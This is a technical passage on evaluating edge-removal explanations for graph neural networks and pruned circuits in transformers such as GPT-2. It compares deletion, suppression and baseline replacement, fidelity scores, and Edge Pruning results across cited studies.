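|---|---|---|
| Left in place | (6 + 3 + 3) / 3 | 4 |
| Structural deletion | 6 / 1 | 6 |
| Message suppression | (6 + 0 + 0) / 3 | 2 |
| Replacement with a baseline of 3 | (6 + 3 + 3) / 3 | 4 |

Deletion raises the value and suppression lowers it. If the network predicts "yes" for any value above 3, only suppression changes the prediction, but if the threshold is 5, only deletion changes it.

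### When deletion and suppression agree

In many GNNs, a layer multiplies each message by a coefficient before combining it with the others. Di Mauro and colleagues prove that deletion and suppression give the same output if every layer meets two conditions:

- Adding a message of zero never changes the combined value.
- The coefficient on each surviving edge stays the same when other edges disappear.

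The proof goes layer by layer. Both procedures start from the same node vectors, so the surviving messages in the first layer are the same. The first condition makes the suppressed messages equivalent to missing ones, and the second keeps the surviving messages' coefficients the same. Every node therefore gets the same new vector, and the argument repeats for the next layer.

The graph isomorphism network (GIN) meets both conditions because it adds messages without coefficients. The graph convolutional network (GCN) also adds messages, but it first multiplies each one by $1/\sqrt{d_u d_v}$, where $d_u$ and $d_v$ are the degrees of the two nodes, counting self-loops. Suppose a node has three neighbours, each with no other neighbours. Its degree is 4 and theirs is 2, so each coefficient is $1/\sqrt{8}$, or about 0.35. Deleting two of the edges lowers the node's degree to 2 and raises the remaining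 coefficient to 0.5. If the message on the remaining edge is 6, it now contributes 3 instead of 2.1.

GATv2, a revised graph attention network, breaks the second condition too. Its attention weights sum to 1 over a node's neighbours, so deleting one neighbour increases the weights of the others. Mean aggregation breaks the first condition because a message of zero still counts in the denominator.

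Di Mauro and colleagues checked this on untrained networks by removing every possible set of edges from a small graph. They recorded the largest difference between the two procedures in the network's logits, the raw class scores that it converts into probabilities. GraphSAGE, another common architecture, can use either a sum or a mean.

| Network | Unaffected by zero messages | Coefficients unaffected by other edges | Largest difference |
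|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | yes | yes | 0.000 |
| GraphSAGE with a sum | yes | yes | 0.000 |
| GCN | yes | no | 0.605 |
| GATv2 | yes | no | 0.715 |
| GraphSAGE with a mean | no | yes | 0.410 |

For layers that add their messages, the first-layer difference at a node $v$ has a simple formula:

$$\Delta_v = \sum_{u\ \text{kept}} \big[c_{uv}^{\text{after}} - c_{uv}^{\text{before}}\big]\; m(u \to v)$$

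Here $c_{uv}$ is the coefficient on the edge from $u$ to $v$, before and after the deletion. The removed messages are absent from the formula because they contribute nothing under either procedure. In the GCN example, the difference at the first layer comes from the 6 surviving messages and the node's self-loop. A deletion test therefore measures the combined effect of losing the deleted messages and rescaling the remaining ones.

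A larger change in the coefficients doesn't always produce a larger difference. If the coefficients on messages of 1 and −1 both rise by 2, the changes cancel. The two conditions are sufficient but not necessary. For example, a mean whose coefficients equal the number of incoming edges breaks both, but the two violations cancel.

### What a baseline leaves in place

GraphMask replaces a removed edge's message with a learned baseline to avoid giving the network unfamiliar inputs, which differs from deleting the message or setting it to zero. If a node adds up messages of 6, 3 and 3, deleting or zeroing the 3s gives 6, but replacing each with a baseline of 3 gives 12. Deletion and zeroing give the same result in GIN, but GraphMask's removal matches them only if the baseline is zero.

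Under sum aggregation, the baseline also preserves information about how many edges GraphMask has blocked. With $n$ blocked edges and a baseline $b$, the node receives:

$$\sum_{u\ \text{kept}} m(u \to v) \; + \; n\,b$$

Suppose a network flags any account with more than 100 contacts, and every contact sends a message of 1. An account with 120 contacts receives a total of 120. With a baseline of 1, GraphMask can close all 120 gates without changing the total, so it will classify every edge as superfluous. But if the analyst deletes the edges, the total falls to 0 and the network no longer flags the account, because the prediction depends on the edges being there rather than on any difference between their messages.

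"Superfluous" in GraphMask's results therefore means replaceable by a constant, not absent without effect.

Even when a node takes the mean of its incoming messages, the number of edges GraphMask blocks can affect the output, as long as at least one message gets through. For example, if one message of 6 gets through alongside two baselines of 3, the mean is 4, but with five baselines it is 3.5. If GraphMask blocks every message, the mean equals the baseline however many messages there were.

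TxGNN's Explainer can leave more information in place because it has a separate baseline for each relation type. A disease whose gene links are all blocked still receives the baseline for gene links, while a disease with no gene links receives nothing of that type, so the network can still distinguish them.

An analyst can check for this by deleting the blocked edges and rerunning the network. If the prediction stays the same, the network did not need those edges. If it changes, the network may have used their presence or number, or the smaller graph may just be unlike anything in its training data. The layer-dropping test on the question-answering network is hard to interpret because it probably removed messages without putting a baseline in their place, which may also have given the network input unlike its training data.

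### Building a ranking one way and testing it another

Many explanation methods involve choosing how to remove edges at two stages, first when perturbing the network to rank its edges, and again when removing the top-ranked edges to measure how far the output falls. Di Mauro and colleagues tested whether the choice made for ranking affects the result of the evaluation.

The edge rankings came from integrated gradients, in two versions that apply the edge multipliers at different points. In the structural version, the multiplier acts before the network computes its degrees or attention weights, so these change with it. In the suppression version, it acts on the finished message. Each ranking was tested under both forms of removal, deleting or suppressing the top 10%, 20% and so on up to 50% of the edges. The score is the area under the curve that plots the fall in the predicted class's logit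 against the share of edges removed.

Write $F_{SM}$ for the area when the ranking is structural and the test uses suppression, and name the other three combinations in the same way. The experiment rests on three comparisons:

$$C_S = F_{SS} - F_{MS}, \qquad C_M = F_{MM} - F_{SM}, \qquad D = C_S + C_M$$

$C_S$ is the structural ranking's lead over the suppression ranking in the structural test, and $C_M$ is the suppression ranking's lead over the structural ranking in the suppression test. If both are positive, each ranking beats the other in its matching test. The interaction $D$ can be positive even when one of them is negative. For example, if $C_S = 2$ and $C_M = -1$, the structural ranking leads by 2 in the structural test and by 1 in the suppression test.

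The experiment used nine graph-classification datasets, four of them synthetic, and three architectures: GIN, GCN and GATv2. The researchers tested GATv2 on only four datasets, which gave 22 combinations of dataset and architecture. For each combination, they trained 40 networks, using ten random seeds at each depth of 2, 3, 4 and 5 layers, and explained up to 50 test graphs per network. They excluded the GCN and GATv2 networks for Tox21, a set of molecules labelled by toxicity, from the main comparison because these networks did little better than guessing. That left 11 combinations where the two forms of removal could differ.

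In the nine GIN combinations, which served as a control, the effects of deletion and suppression on the logit never differed by more than 0.00001. A difference this small is consistent with rounding error and is good evidence that the code for the two procedures was correct.

For the other 11 combinations, the table shows the results for integrated gradients and for GNNExplainer, which the researchers also built in both versions:

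| Dataset and architecture | Integrated gradients, $C_S$ | Integrated gradients, $C_M$ | GNNExplainer, $C_S$ | GNNExplainer, $C_M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs, GCN | −0.548 | 0.285 | 1.380 | −0.319 |
| BA-MultiShapes, GCN | 1.491 | 1.632 | −0.141 | −0.705 |
| SPMotif, GCN | 0.090 | 0.407 | 0.083 | −0.259 |
| Synth-Dist, GCN | −0.112 | 1.243 | −0.021 | 0.063 |
| MUTAG, GCN | 0.438 | 0.300 | 0.046 | 0.039 |
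| Mutagenicity, GCN | 0.892 | 0.222 | 0.380 | 0.031 |
| BACE, GCN | 0.484 | 0.353 | 0.230 | −0.021 |
| Reddit-Binary, GCN | 0.572 | 0.681 | 0.093 | −0.045 |
| MUTAG, GATv2 | 0.132 | 0.165 | 0.037 | 0.000 |
| Mutagenicity, GATv2 | 0.168 | 0.107 | 0.105 | 0.030 |
| BACE, GATv2 | 0.333 | 0.200 | 0.189 | 0.036 |

With integrated gradients, the interaction was positive in 10 of the 11 combinations, and in all ten the sign was the same for every seed. In nine combinations, each ranking did best in its own test. A benchmark that uses only one form of removal therefore tends to favour explanations built with the same form.

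The exception, GCN on BA-2Motifs, had an average interaction of −0.263, with a confidence interval that included zero. This average combines networks of different depths, and the interaction fell from +0.43 for two-layer networks to −0.92 for four-layer ones.

The results also depend on the output measure. Comparing the predicted class's logit with those of the other classes, instead of using it alone, gave a positive interaction in nine combinations. Using the predicted class's probability gave a positive interaction in ten, but not the same ten.

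They also varied what counted as one edge. A GNN represents an undirected link, such as a chemical bond, as two directed edges, so removing one leaves the other in place. When they ranked and removed both directions together, all 11 combinations had a positive interaction and each ranking did best in its own test.

The results for GNNExplainer are much less regular. Each ranking did best in its own test in only four of the 11 combinations. In another four, all with GCN, the structural version did best in both tests. Much of this irregularity may be noise in the method, since rerunning GNNExplainer on the same graph often produced a ranking only weakly correlated with the first. In a separate pilot, the rankings had not reliably settled even after 1,600 training steps. The researchers therefore treat these results as exploratory.

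A more informative comparison avoids building two masks. It takes the rankings from PyTorch Geometric's GNNExplainer, which masks messages after normalisation, and scores each one under both deletion and suppression. The two scores differed clearly in seven of the 11 combinations. Deletion gave the larger fall in some and suppression in others, so no fixed correction could convert one score into the other.

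Di Mauro and colleagues do not claim that either form of removal is correct. Deletion suits asking what would happen if the relation did not exist, and suppression suits asking whether the network used the message. Both can put the network in an unfamiliar state, because deletion can produce chemically implausible molecules and suppression can produce internal values that never occurred in training. A larger fall in the output shows only that the network is sensitive to that form of removal, not that the explanation is better.

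The experiment also can't separate the effect of the GATv2 architecture from that of the data, because all three GATv2 combinations involve molecules. The researchers chose the logit as their main measure after discarding an earlier run, so they do not present the study as cleanly preregistered. Suppression in this experiment meant replacement with zero, so it did not test the kind of baseline GraphMask uses. The researchers recommend that anyone who reports a fidelity score also state how edges were removed, how the output was measured, which class the score refers to and what counts as one edge.

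*Amortised Post-Hoc Explanation with Exact Preservation for Dynamic Graph Anomaly Detectors* (Nekka, Seba and colleagues, 2026) makes part of this choice explicit. Its method explains why a detector called StrGNN flags an interaction in a changing network, such as an unusual message between two users. The method suppresses messages in the sense used above, because it multiplies each message inside StrGNN by a mask value and divides by node degrees taken from the unmasked graph.

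When every mask value is 1, the detector's output is exactly the same as without the mask, whether the degrees are kept fixed or recomputed, because no edge is missing. Keeping the degrees fixed makes a difference only when some mask values fall below 1, and the scores then describe the effect of suppressing edges, not removing them.

Those scores are modest. When the detector keeps only the top fifth of the evidence, its confidence falls by 74% of the largest possible drop, compared with 82% when it keeps a random fifth. Fitting a separate mask to each interaction does better, at 56%, but a small change to the input reorders those masks much more than it reorders the detector's ranking. The test covers one detector and one dataset, with three random seeds.

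### Necessity and sufficiency

Fidelity scores come in two kinds. A necessity score removes the explanation $S$ from the graph $G$ and measures how much the output changes. A sufficiency score removes everything else. In terms of the probability $p$ that the network gives to the class being explained:

$$\text{Fid}^{+} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{G} \big|\,p(G) - p(G \setminus S)\,\big|, \qquad \text{Fid}^{-} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{G} \big|\,p(G) - p(S)\,\big|$$

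$N$ is the number of graphs. A good explanation should have high $\text{Fid}^{+}$ and low $\text{Fid}^{-}$. The deletion areas in the crossed experiment are necessity scores.

An explanation can do well on both scores and still be wrong about what the network used. In the star graph with three green edges and two orange ones, the network answers that green is more frequent. Keeping only one green edge preserves this answer, while removing that edge changes it, because two edges of each colour remain. If we score only the answer, that single edge is therefore both sufficient and necessary.

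The gold standard of five edges and the whole graph also get perfect scores. An evaluator who prefers the smallest explanation with a perfect score would choose the single edge, which is the result of hindsight bias.

### Graphs unlike the training data

The out-of-distribution objection is that a fidelity score can also be low or high because of how the network handles unfamiliar inputs. Removing most of a graph produces an input unlike the training data, so the prediction may change even if the removed edges carried no useful information.

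In *GInX-Eval*, Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023) tested whether removing edges lowers accuracy partly because the reduced graphs are unlike those the network was trained on. They used synthetic graphs with planted motifs and a deliberately bad explanation that ranked the edges in the reverse of the correct order. Removing the top-ranked edges should not have lowered accuracy, because those edges were irrelevant, but it did. After they trained the network further on the reduced graphs, accuracy no longer fell, so at least part of the original drop was due to the unfamiliar graphs.

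GInX-Eval, a proposed evaluation method, removes a fraction of the top-ranked edges from every graph, continues training the network on what remains and measures its test accuracy. If accuracy falls even after this training, the removed edges contained information that the remaining ones could not replace.

The further training answers this objection, but it produces a different network, so the score no longer measures how much the original relied on an edge. If the original relied heavily on an edge that the retrained network can do without, as with the word vectors in Li and colleagues' experiment, GInX-Eval would score that edge as uninformative. Amara and colleagues acknowledge that correlated edges can hide each other's importance in this way. On MUTAG, accuracy was still 85% after a random half of the edges were removed, which suggests that many edges are redundant.

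They conclude that several methods, including integrated gradients and PGExplainer, identify important edges no better than chance. This is weaker evidence against these methods than it seems, because on every dataset with known explanations except one, removing random edges lowered accuracy about as much as removing the correct ones. On those datasets, we can't learn much from the test about explanations that are only partly correct.

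Amara and colleagues also found that the three best methods on ordinary fidelity scores differed between "hard" and "soft" removal in five of their six datasets. Hard removal is structural deletion. Soft removal sets an edge's weight to zero, which is not the same as message suppression in their networks. In one of the layer types they describe, the network adds a transformed version of the weight to the neighbour's vector, so the vector is still passed on when the weight is zero. They observe that networks can still learn from edges removed in this way.

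Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, test an explanation by using it to train a new network. They penalize the network for responding to nodes outside the explanation, then measure its accuracy on graphs that differ from the training set, such as heavier molecules. They reason that an explanation that captures the real cause of the label should help the network on new kinds of graph. Their score is the percentage improvement over a network trained without the penalty.

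They trained 11,200 networks and tested eight explanation methods, including GraphMask. On MUTAG, most methods improved accuracy, but by much less than expert annotations did. On synthetic graphs with planted triangles, many methods scored exactly zero. In discussing the results, they name only PGExplainer and a gradient method as exceptions and draw no separate conclusion about GraphMask.

The zeros show little about the methods themselves. Zhang and colleagues reduce each method's output to the connected pattern it highlights most often, then mark every match in every graph. On the synthetic graphs, this pattern was often just a path of three nodes. Such paths occur almost everywhere, so every node counted as important and the penalty had nothing to apply to. The procedure also discards GraphMask's separate result for each layer.

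The positive scores also call for caution because, for each data split, the researchers report the largest improvement among the three other splits. If a useless explanation were equally likely to help or hurt on each split, independently of the others, the largest of three results would be positive seven times out of eight. Even a reliable score of this kind would measure whether an explanation matches the cause of the labels, so a faithful explanation of a network that relies on a spurious pattern should score badly.

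### Explanations that pass the tests and explain nothing

Testing whether fidelity scores can detect a false explanation requires explanations that are known to be false. Azzolin and colleagues produced them with self-explaining networks, which select part of the graph as an explanation and predict from that part. They trained the networks to classify accurately while selecting irrelevant nodes, such as background pixels in images of digits or punctuation in sentences. The networks learned to encode the answer in which irrelevant nodes they selected, and in most cases their accuracy barely fell.

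The researchers then measured how many of these explanations each score rejected. A perfect score would reject all of them. The table gives the range over three kinds of self-explaining network:

| Test | Coloured nodes | Digits | Molecules | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the explanation ($\text{Fid}^{-}$) | 12–32% | 65–93% | 21–70% | 8–51% |
| Remove the explanation ($\text{Fid}^{+}$) | 15–27% | 38–58% | 4–5% | 9–44% |
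| Remove random edges outside it | 0–11% | 99% | 70–75% | 4–14% |
| Swap the rest for part of another graph | 0–3% | 99% | 99% | 7–14% |
| Restore various parts of the rest | 48–49% | 100% | 94–97% | 49–62% |

The first four tests were already in use. Each missed most of the false explanations on at least one dataset, but none did so on every dataset. For instance, swapping in part of another graph exposed nearly all the false explanations for digits and molecules but almost none for coloured nodes.

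The earlier coloured-node task shows how a false explanation can pass. The network compares red and blue nodes but selects a green node for "no" (blue is not ahead) and a violet node for "yes". Suppose it has selected green. A sufficiency test that keeps only that node leaves no red or blue nodes, so blue is still not ahead and the network selects green again. Removing random edges has no effect either, because the answer depends on nodes. A necessity test can even support the explanation, because removing the green node removes the network's signal and changes its output.

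Azzolin and colleagues designed the test in the last row to close this gap. It keeps the explanation and restores different parts of the original graph to find any combination that changes the prediction. Restoring some blue nodes without the red ones would change the answer from "no" to "yes", which shows that the network was using the blue nodes. The test caught only about half of the false explanations for coloured nodes with 50 attempts per graph, and up to about 65% with more.

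The test may reject a faithful explanation because a partly restored graph may be unlike the graphs the network was trained on. It also can't detect an explanation that includes too much. One network selected whole sentences as its explanations, and the test rejected none of them.

Self-explaining networks also gave false explanations without being deliberately trained to do so. One such network classified digits with 87% accuracy while highlighting background pixels, and the new test rejected 99.5% of its explanations. On sentences, a network of the same kind highlighted emotional words, and the test rejected about 4% of its explanations.

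The code doesn't apply directly to post-hoc masks, because the network under study is frozen. Such masks can still preserve the known answer by removing evidence against it, as GNNExplainer does on the star graphs. An ordinary sufficiency score would not detect this.

Restoring parts of the graph would often detect it. This test resembles the condition for prime implicant explanations, so on the star graph it would reject a single green edge but accept the three green edges without the orange ones.

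The equivalent test for GraphMask would reopen random subsets of the closed gates, restoring the messages they blocked. If those messages are superfluous in every combination, the prediction should stay the same whichever ones are restored. Schlichtkrull and colleagues' published tests remove retained messages at random but do not restore blocked ones.

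## The same technique applied to connections inside transformers

The networks in the earlier sections all received a graph as part of their input. A language model that reads plain text does not, but its components pass vectors to one another, and an analyst can treat those connections as edges. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, learned gates for these edges much as GraphMask does for messages.

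### Components as nodes

A transformer has two main kinds of component. Attention heads copy information between positions in the text, and feed-forward layers process each position separately. Every component adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, which later components read. The output of component $i$ is therefore:

$$y_i = f_i\Big(y_0 + \sum_{1 \le j < i} y_j\Big)$$

Here $y_0$ is the initial representation of the text, and the sum covers the components upstream of $i$. Each term works like a message, so the graph has an edge from each component to every later one that receives its output. Bhaskar and colleagues also split each attention head into parts with separate incoming edges, because a head's input determines both where it attends and what it copies. The resulting graph for GPT-2 Small, a language model with 117 million parameters, has more than 32,000 edges.

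The edges in GPT-2's component graph are the same for every sentence, whereas syntactic links, such as the subject link between "Sequa" and "makes" in "Sequa makes engines", depend on the sentence's grammar. The graph's edges also don't join words. An edge from a head to a feed-forward layer carries a vector for every position in the text, and information moves between words inside the attention heads, which are nodes in this graph. Pruning edges can therefore show that one component's output matters to another, but not that the model used the relation between "Sequa" and "makes".

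Researchers call the subgraph that remains after pruning a circuit.

### How Edge Pruning works

Edge Pruning freezes the model and puts a gate $z_{ji}$ on every edge:

$$y_i = f_i\Big(\sum_{0 \le j < i} \big[z_{ji}\, y_j + (1 - z_{ji})\, \tilde y_j\big]\Big)$$

This is the same mixture as in GraphMask, except that the replacement is $\tilde y_j$ instead of a learned constant. $\tilde y_j$ is the output of component $j$ when the model reads a corrupted prompt, a slightly changed text that calls for a different answer. In indirect object identification (IOI), for example, the model has to continue "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". The corrupted prompt is the same text with other names.

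Suppose a component reads 1 from the initial representation, 2 from head A and 5 from head B, for a total of 8. If head B sends 3 on the corrupted prompt, blocking its edge replaces the 5 with 3 and lowers the total to 6. If head A sends 2 on both prompts, blocking its edge changes nothing, even if the component couldn't work without that 2. A head that only registers that a name should come next is therefore likely to be left out of the circuit. The circuit explains how the model chooses one name over another, but it may omit other things the model needs to complete the sentence.

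Because each component now reads its own mixture, the model can't keep a single running total. It has to store every component's output separately, which takes more memory.

The gates follow the hard concrete distribution, with one trainable location per edge. Bhaskar and colleagues added a second set of gates that switch off all of a component's outgoing edges at once, because training had trouble removing enough edges without them. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the outputs of the model and the circuit, plus a term that pushes the share of removed edges, $s$, towards a target $t$:

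$$\mathcal{L} = D_{\text{KL}} + \lambda_1 (t - s) + \lambda_2 (t - s)^2$$

Training adjusts both multipliers by gradient ascent, as GraphMask does with its single multiplier. In the GPT-2 experiments, the target rose from 0 over the first 2,500 of 3,000 steps. Runs usually settled slightly below the target, so some targets were set as high as 1.1. No circuit can reach that value, but it keeps up the pressure to remove edges. After training, the method rounds every gate to 0 or 1.

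| | GraphMask | Edge Pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the edges | input graph | model architecture |
| Gate distribution | hard concrete | hard concrete |
| What determines a gate | classifier shared by all edges in a layer | a separate trainable number for each edge |
| Result | one mask per example | one mask per task |
| The analyst sets | largest acceptable change in output | share of edges to remove |
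| Training minimises | number of open gates | change in output |
| A blocked edge carries | a learned constant | the activation from a corrupted prompt |

When given a target number of edges, the method returns a small circuit even if no small circuit can perform the task. Bhaskar and colleagues show a circuit for choosing between "he" and "she" that omits 99.79% of the edges and is only 55% accurate. An analyst has to check how far the circuit's output diverges from the full model's before interpreting the remaining edges.

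Like TxGNN's single mask, one mask for a whole task protects against hindsight bias but can't show which edges mattered for a particular prompt. *MechRL* (2026) shares more across tasks by training a single edge-pruning policy on twelve behaviours of GPT-2 Small and applying it to a behaviour left out of training.

Unlike GraphMask, Edge Pruning can keep one of two interchangeable edges while dropping the other, because each edge has its own gate parameter.

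The corrupted activation is also a milder replacement than a constant, because it varies from prompt to prompt and retains the information that both versions of the prompt share.

### Results from 2024

Bhaskar and colleagues compared Edge Pruning with two earlier methods. ACDC tries removing one edge at a time and keeps the removal if the output changes by less than a threshold. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of every removal from gradients. On a version of IOI with 30 sentence templates, an Edge Pruning circuit with 98.8% of the edges removed was as faithful as an ACDC circuit with 96.8% removed, which had 2.65 times as many edges.

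The next table compares the three with 96.6% of edges removed from each. A circuit that gave the two names equal probability would have a divergence of 0.69.

| Method | Divergence, 200 examples | Time | Divergence, 100,000 examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | – | – |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

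On simpler tasks, such as IOI with a single template, the three methods were much closer.

Bhaskar and colleagues also ran a test with known answers, as Schlichtkrull and colleagues had done with star graphs. They used Tracr, a tool that compiles short programs into transformers, so they knew the correct edges from the program. One program computes the share of x's so far in a sequence, and the other reverses a list. Edge Pruning recovered both circuits exactly. However, this test set blocked edges to zero, so it doesn't validate replacing them with values from corrupted prompts. The two small compiled programs also probably contain fewer redundant routes than a trained language model.

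The largest experiment used CodeLlama-13B, a model more than 100 times the size of GPT-2 Small, on true-or-false expressions such as "(True and False) or True". Bhaskar and colleagues pruned it once with prompts that gave an instruction and once with prompts that gave worked examples:

| Edges in use | Number | Accuracy with an instruction | Accuracy with worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,872,820 | 82.00% | 89.25% |
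| Instruction circuit | 1,041 | 79.25% | 74.50% |
| Worked-example circuit | 1,464 | 75.75% | 87.25% |
| Edges in both circuits | 653 | 72.50% | 68.25% |

Each circuit has less than 0.04% of the model's edges. The edges that the two circuits share make up 62.7% of the smaller one, while two random sets of these sizes would share less than one edge on average. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that the same mechanism accounts for much of the model's performance in both settings.

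The 653 edges are 35% of those that appear in either circuit. Circuits from repeated GPT-2 runs on a single task overlapped by 50% to 70% by the same measure, even though the runs differed only in the random starting values of the masks. Some of the difference between the CodeLlama circuits may therefore come from chance rather than the prompts. Pruning CodeLlama twice with the same kind of prompt would show how much.

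Even a circuit of 1,041 edges is hard to read. Bhaskar and colleagues traced one pair of heads in the worked-example circuit. One head attends from "and" or "or" to the value before it, and the other attends from the value after it back to the operator. The researchers suggest that the pair computes the expression's value, but say this needs further testing.

### Why a redundant route disappears

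In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain why repeated runs can keep different edges. They distinguish three ways a component can combine its inputs. An AND connection needs all of them, an OR connection needs any one, and an ADDER connection sums their separate effects.

They built a toy transformer in which two heads feed one component. Each head sends 1, except in the ADDER version, where the second sends 1.5. A blocked edge carries 0. For the OR connection, the component computes $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where $x$ is the sum of its inputs, so it outputs 1 whenever $x$ is at least 1.

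| Edges kept | AND | OR | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| First only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Second only | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the loss is the squared change in output plus 0.1 for each edge kept. For the OR connection, the loss is 0.2 with both edges, 0.1 with one and 1 with neither. The best solution therefore drops one edge, although both heads were sending their signal in the original run. For the AND connection, the loss is 0.2 with both edges but 1.1 with only one. Edge Pruning's sparsity target has the same effect as the penalty per edge, because dropping a redundant edge allows another edge that changes the output to be kept.

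Edge Pruning kept one of the two OR edges in the toy model, and the initial mask values determined which one. ACDC also kept one, and its search order determined which. EAP found neither, because it scores each edge while the other is still in place.

An OR connection may also explain a result in Bhaskar and colleagues' appendix. They removed edges one at a time from the full model and from the circuit. Edges that mattered in the model also mattered in the circuit, but some that made no difference in the model made a small difference in the circuit. We would expect this if pruning had removed the alternative route. Bhaskar and colleagues likewise mention missing backup components as a possible cause, and advise checking any finding from a circuit on the full model.

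Chen, Yang and colleagues recover the missing OR edges by reversing the procedure. They run the model on the corrupted prompt, give blocked edges their activations from the original prompt, and look for a circuit that preserves the corrupted output. In the toy OR connection, that output is 0, and a 1 on either edge would change it, so the circuit has to keep both edges. The reversed procedure can miss AND edges instead, because keeping one edge is enough to hold an AND connection at 0.

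For Edge Pruning, they ran the procedure in both directions and averaged the two masks. The resulting circuits were about as faithful as ordinary ones of the same size, but removing them from GPT-2 did more damage, so these circuits had captured more of the routes the model could use. They also varied less between runs: for IOI circuits of 1,000 edges, the average number of edges that differed between two runs fell by about 90.

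In these combined circuits, Edge Pruning kept few OR edges. It kept about as few AND edges, which the toy model doesn't predict. Chen, Yang and colleagues suggest that training suppresses AND edges because each accounts for only part of the connection's effect.

Their labels may also be partly responsible. They label an edge OR if only the reversed procedure keeps it, AND if only the ordinary procedure keeps it, and ADDER if both do. In the toy OR connection, the ordinary procedure keeps one edge and the reversed procedure keeps both, so one of the two OR edges would be labeled ADDER. The counts therefore can't establish how common each kind of connection is in GPT-2.

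### Circuits that share few edges

If redundant routes are common, two circuits can share few edges even when they come from the same model and task. This matters for *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (Daniels, Davis and colleagues, 2025), which uses Edge Pruning to argue that a model has two separate mechanisms.

They trained a small transformer on several interleaved number sequences, each marked by its own label. When a sequence resumes, the model has only the label to go on for its first prediction. For the second, it could instead recognise the sequence from the numbers it has just seen. Daniels and colleagues pruned the model separately for each prediction, using five sequences in one fixed arrangement:

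| Edges in use | Number | Error on first prediction | Error on second prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 32,936 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| Circuit for the first prediction | 200 | 0.01 | 0.64 |
| Circuit for the second prediction | 40 | 0.32 | 0.02 |

The two circuits shared no edges, and each did badly on the other's prediction. But each also had five times the full model's error on its own prediction, so both left out something the model uses.

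A later study makes the lack of overlap less conclusive. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) reran Edge Pruning on IOI with different random seeds. With the usual KL loss, the two least similar circuits overlapped by 34%. With a loss that rewarded only the right name, the lowest overlap fell to 6.4%, while average accuracy was 98.65%. Daniels and colleagues had also replaced the KL loss with a measure of task error, so two of their runs for the same prediction might also have shared few edges.

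Their stronger evidence comes from changing the input. When they gave the model the wrong label, its first prediction followed that label and was wrong, but its later predictions stayed almost as accurate as before. This result supports two mechanisms and doesn't depend on which edges pruning kept.

Chen, Jin and colleagues argue that a language model has many separate mechanisms for the same task, all active in normal operation. They added a penalty for reusing edges to another pruning method, DiscoGP, and found two IOI circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges that shared only 96 edges. Each circuit answered every prompt correctly with all other edges set to zero.

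The paper's own figures complicate this conclusion. Removing the smaller circuit from the model lowered accuracy to 46%, even though 1,193 of the larger circuit's edges were still in place. If the larger circuit could do the task independently in the intact model, accuracy should have stayed high, unless both circuits needed the 96 edges they share. The larger circuit may instead work only when the rest of the model is switched off, so its success in isolation doesn't show that it does the task in the intact model.

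They also found three edges in GPT-2 that testing one edge at a time would miss. Removing any one of them left IOI accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%. The three edges lie in sequence on a single path, so they are not simply alternatives, although the result looks like an OR connection. With all three excluded, the search still found good circuits for each of the two name orders separately, but not for both together. Which edges seem essential therefore depends on which prompts the analyst groups into one task.

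### Where pruned circuits and the model disagree

Recent tests of circuits go beyond checking for a low average divergence. A basic one compares the circuit with random sets of edges. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), all 75 circuits beat 100 random sets of the same size. This shows that not just any small set would do, but a circuit that dropped half of every OR connection could also pass this test.

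Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, checked whether circuits reproduce a model's mistakes. They compared GPT-2 Small's choice between the two names in IOI prompts with the choices of three Edge Pruning circuits of 256 to 268 edges, using three ways of filling the blocked edges:

| Blocked edges carry | Same choice when GPT-2 is right | Same choice when GPT-2 is wrong |
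|---|---|---|
| Average activation | 98% | 11% |
| Activation from a corrupted prompt | 94% | 18% |
| Learned constant | 99% | 15% |

There are only two names to choose from, so a circuit that doesn't reproduce GPT-2's error gives the right answer. The circuits therefore solved more than 80% of the prompts that GPT-2 got wrong, which makes them better at the task than the model they are supposed to explain. Using a learned constant as the replacement, as GraphMask does, did not fix this.

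Part of the reason may be that errors are rare. In one of the study's test sets, GPT-2 made 225 errors in 26,000 prompts, so a circuit can miss nearly all of them with little effect on its average divergence. But rarity doesn't explain everything, because when the researchers gave errors half the total weight in ACDC's search, the share of errors reproduced rose only from 9% to 37%, and agreement on the other prompts fell from 99% to 91%.

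They then added components back to an IOI circuit that earlier researchers had worked out by hand. Restoring 63 combinations of attention head and text position raised the share of errors reproduced from 14% to 75% on new prompts, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 points. These heads had little effect on most prompts but helped produce the model's wrong answers.

The faithfulness score can also rank the wrong circuit higher. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of equal-sized circuits on how often each gave the model's answer to new prompts. Across four automated methods, including ACDC and EAP, the circuit with the better KL score matched the model's answer less often in 13% to 24% of pairs. Some disagreement between the two measures is unavoidable, because even a small divergence can change the answer when two answers are almost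 equally likely.

The score's accuracy depends heavily on what the blocked edges carry. Geng and colleagues studied a task in which the model completes a range of years with a later year. They made small and large changes to a known circuit for this task and ranked the results. The score misranked 4.4% of pairs when blocked edges carried activations from other prompts, and 53.4% when they carried zeros. They also found that restoring some of the intact model's signals reversed 96 of 100 persistent misrankings. Their measure of agreement with the model has a similar limitation, because it also fills the blocked edges with activations from other prompts.
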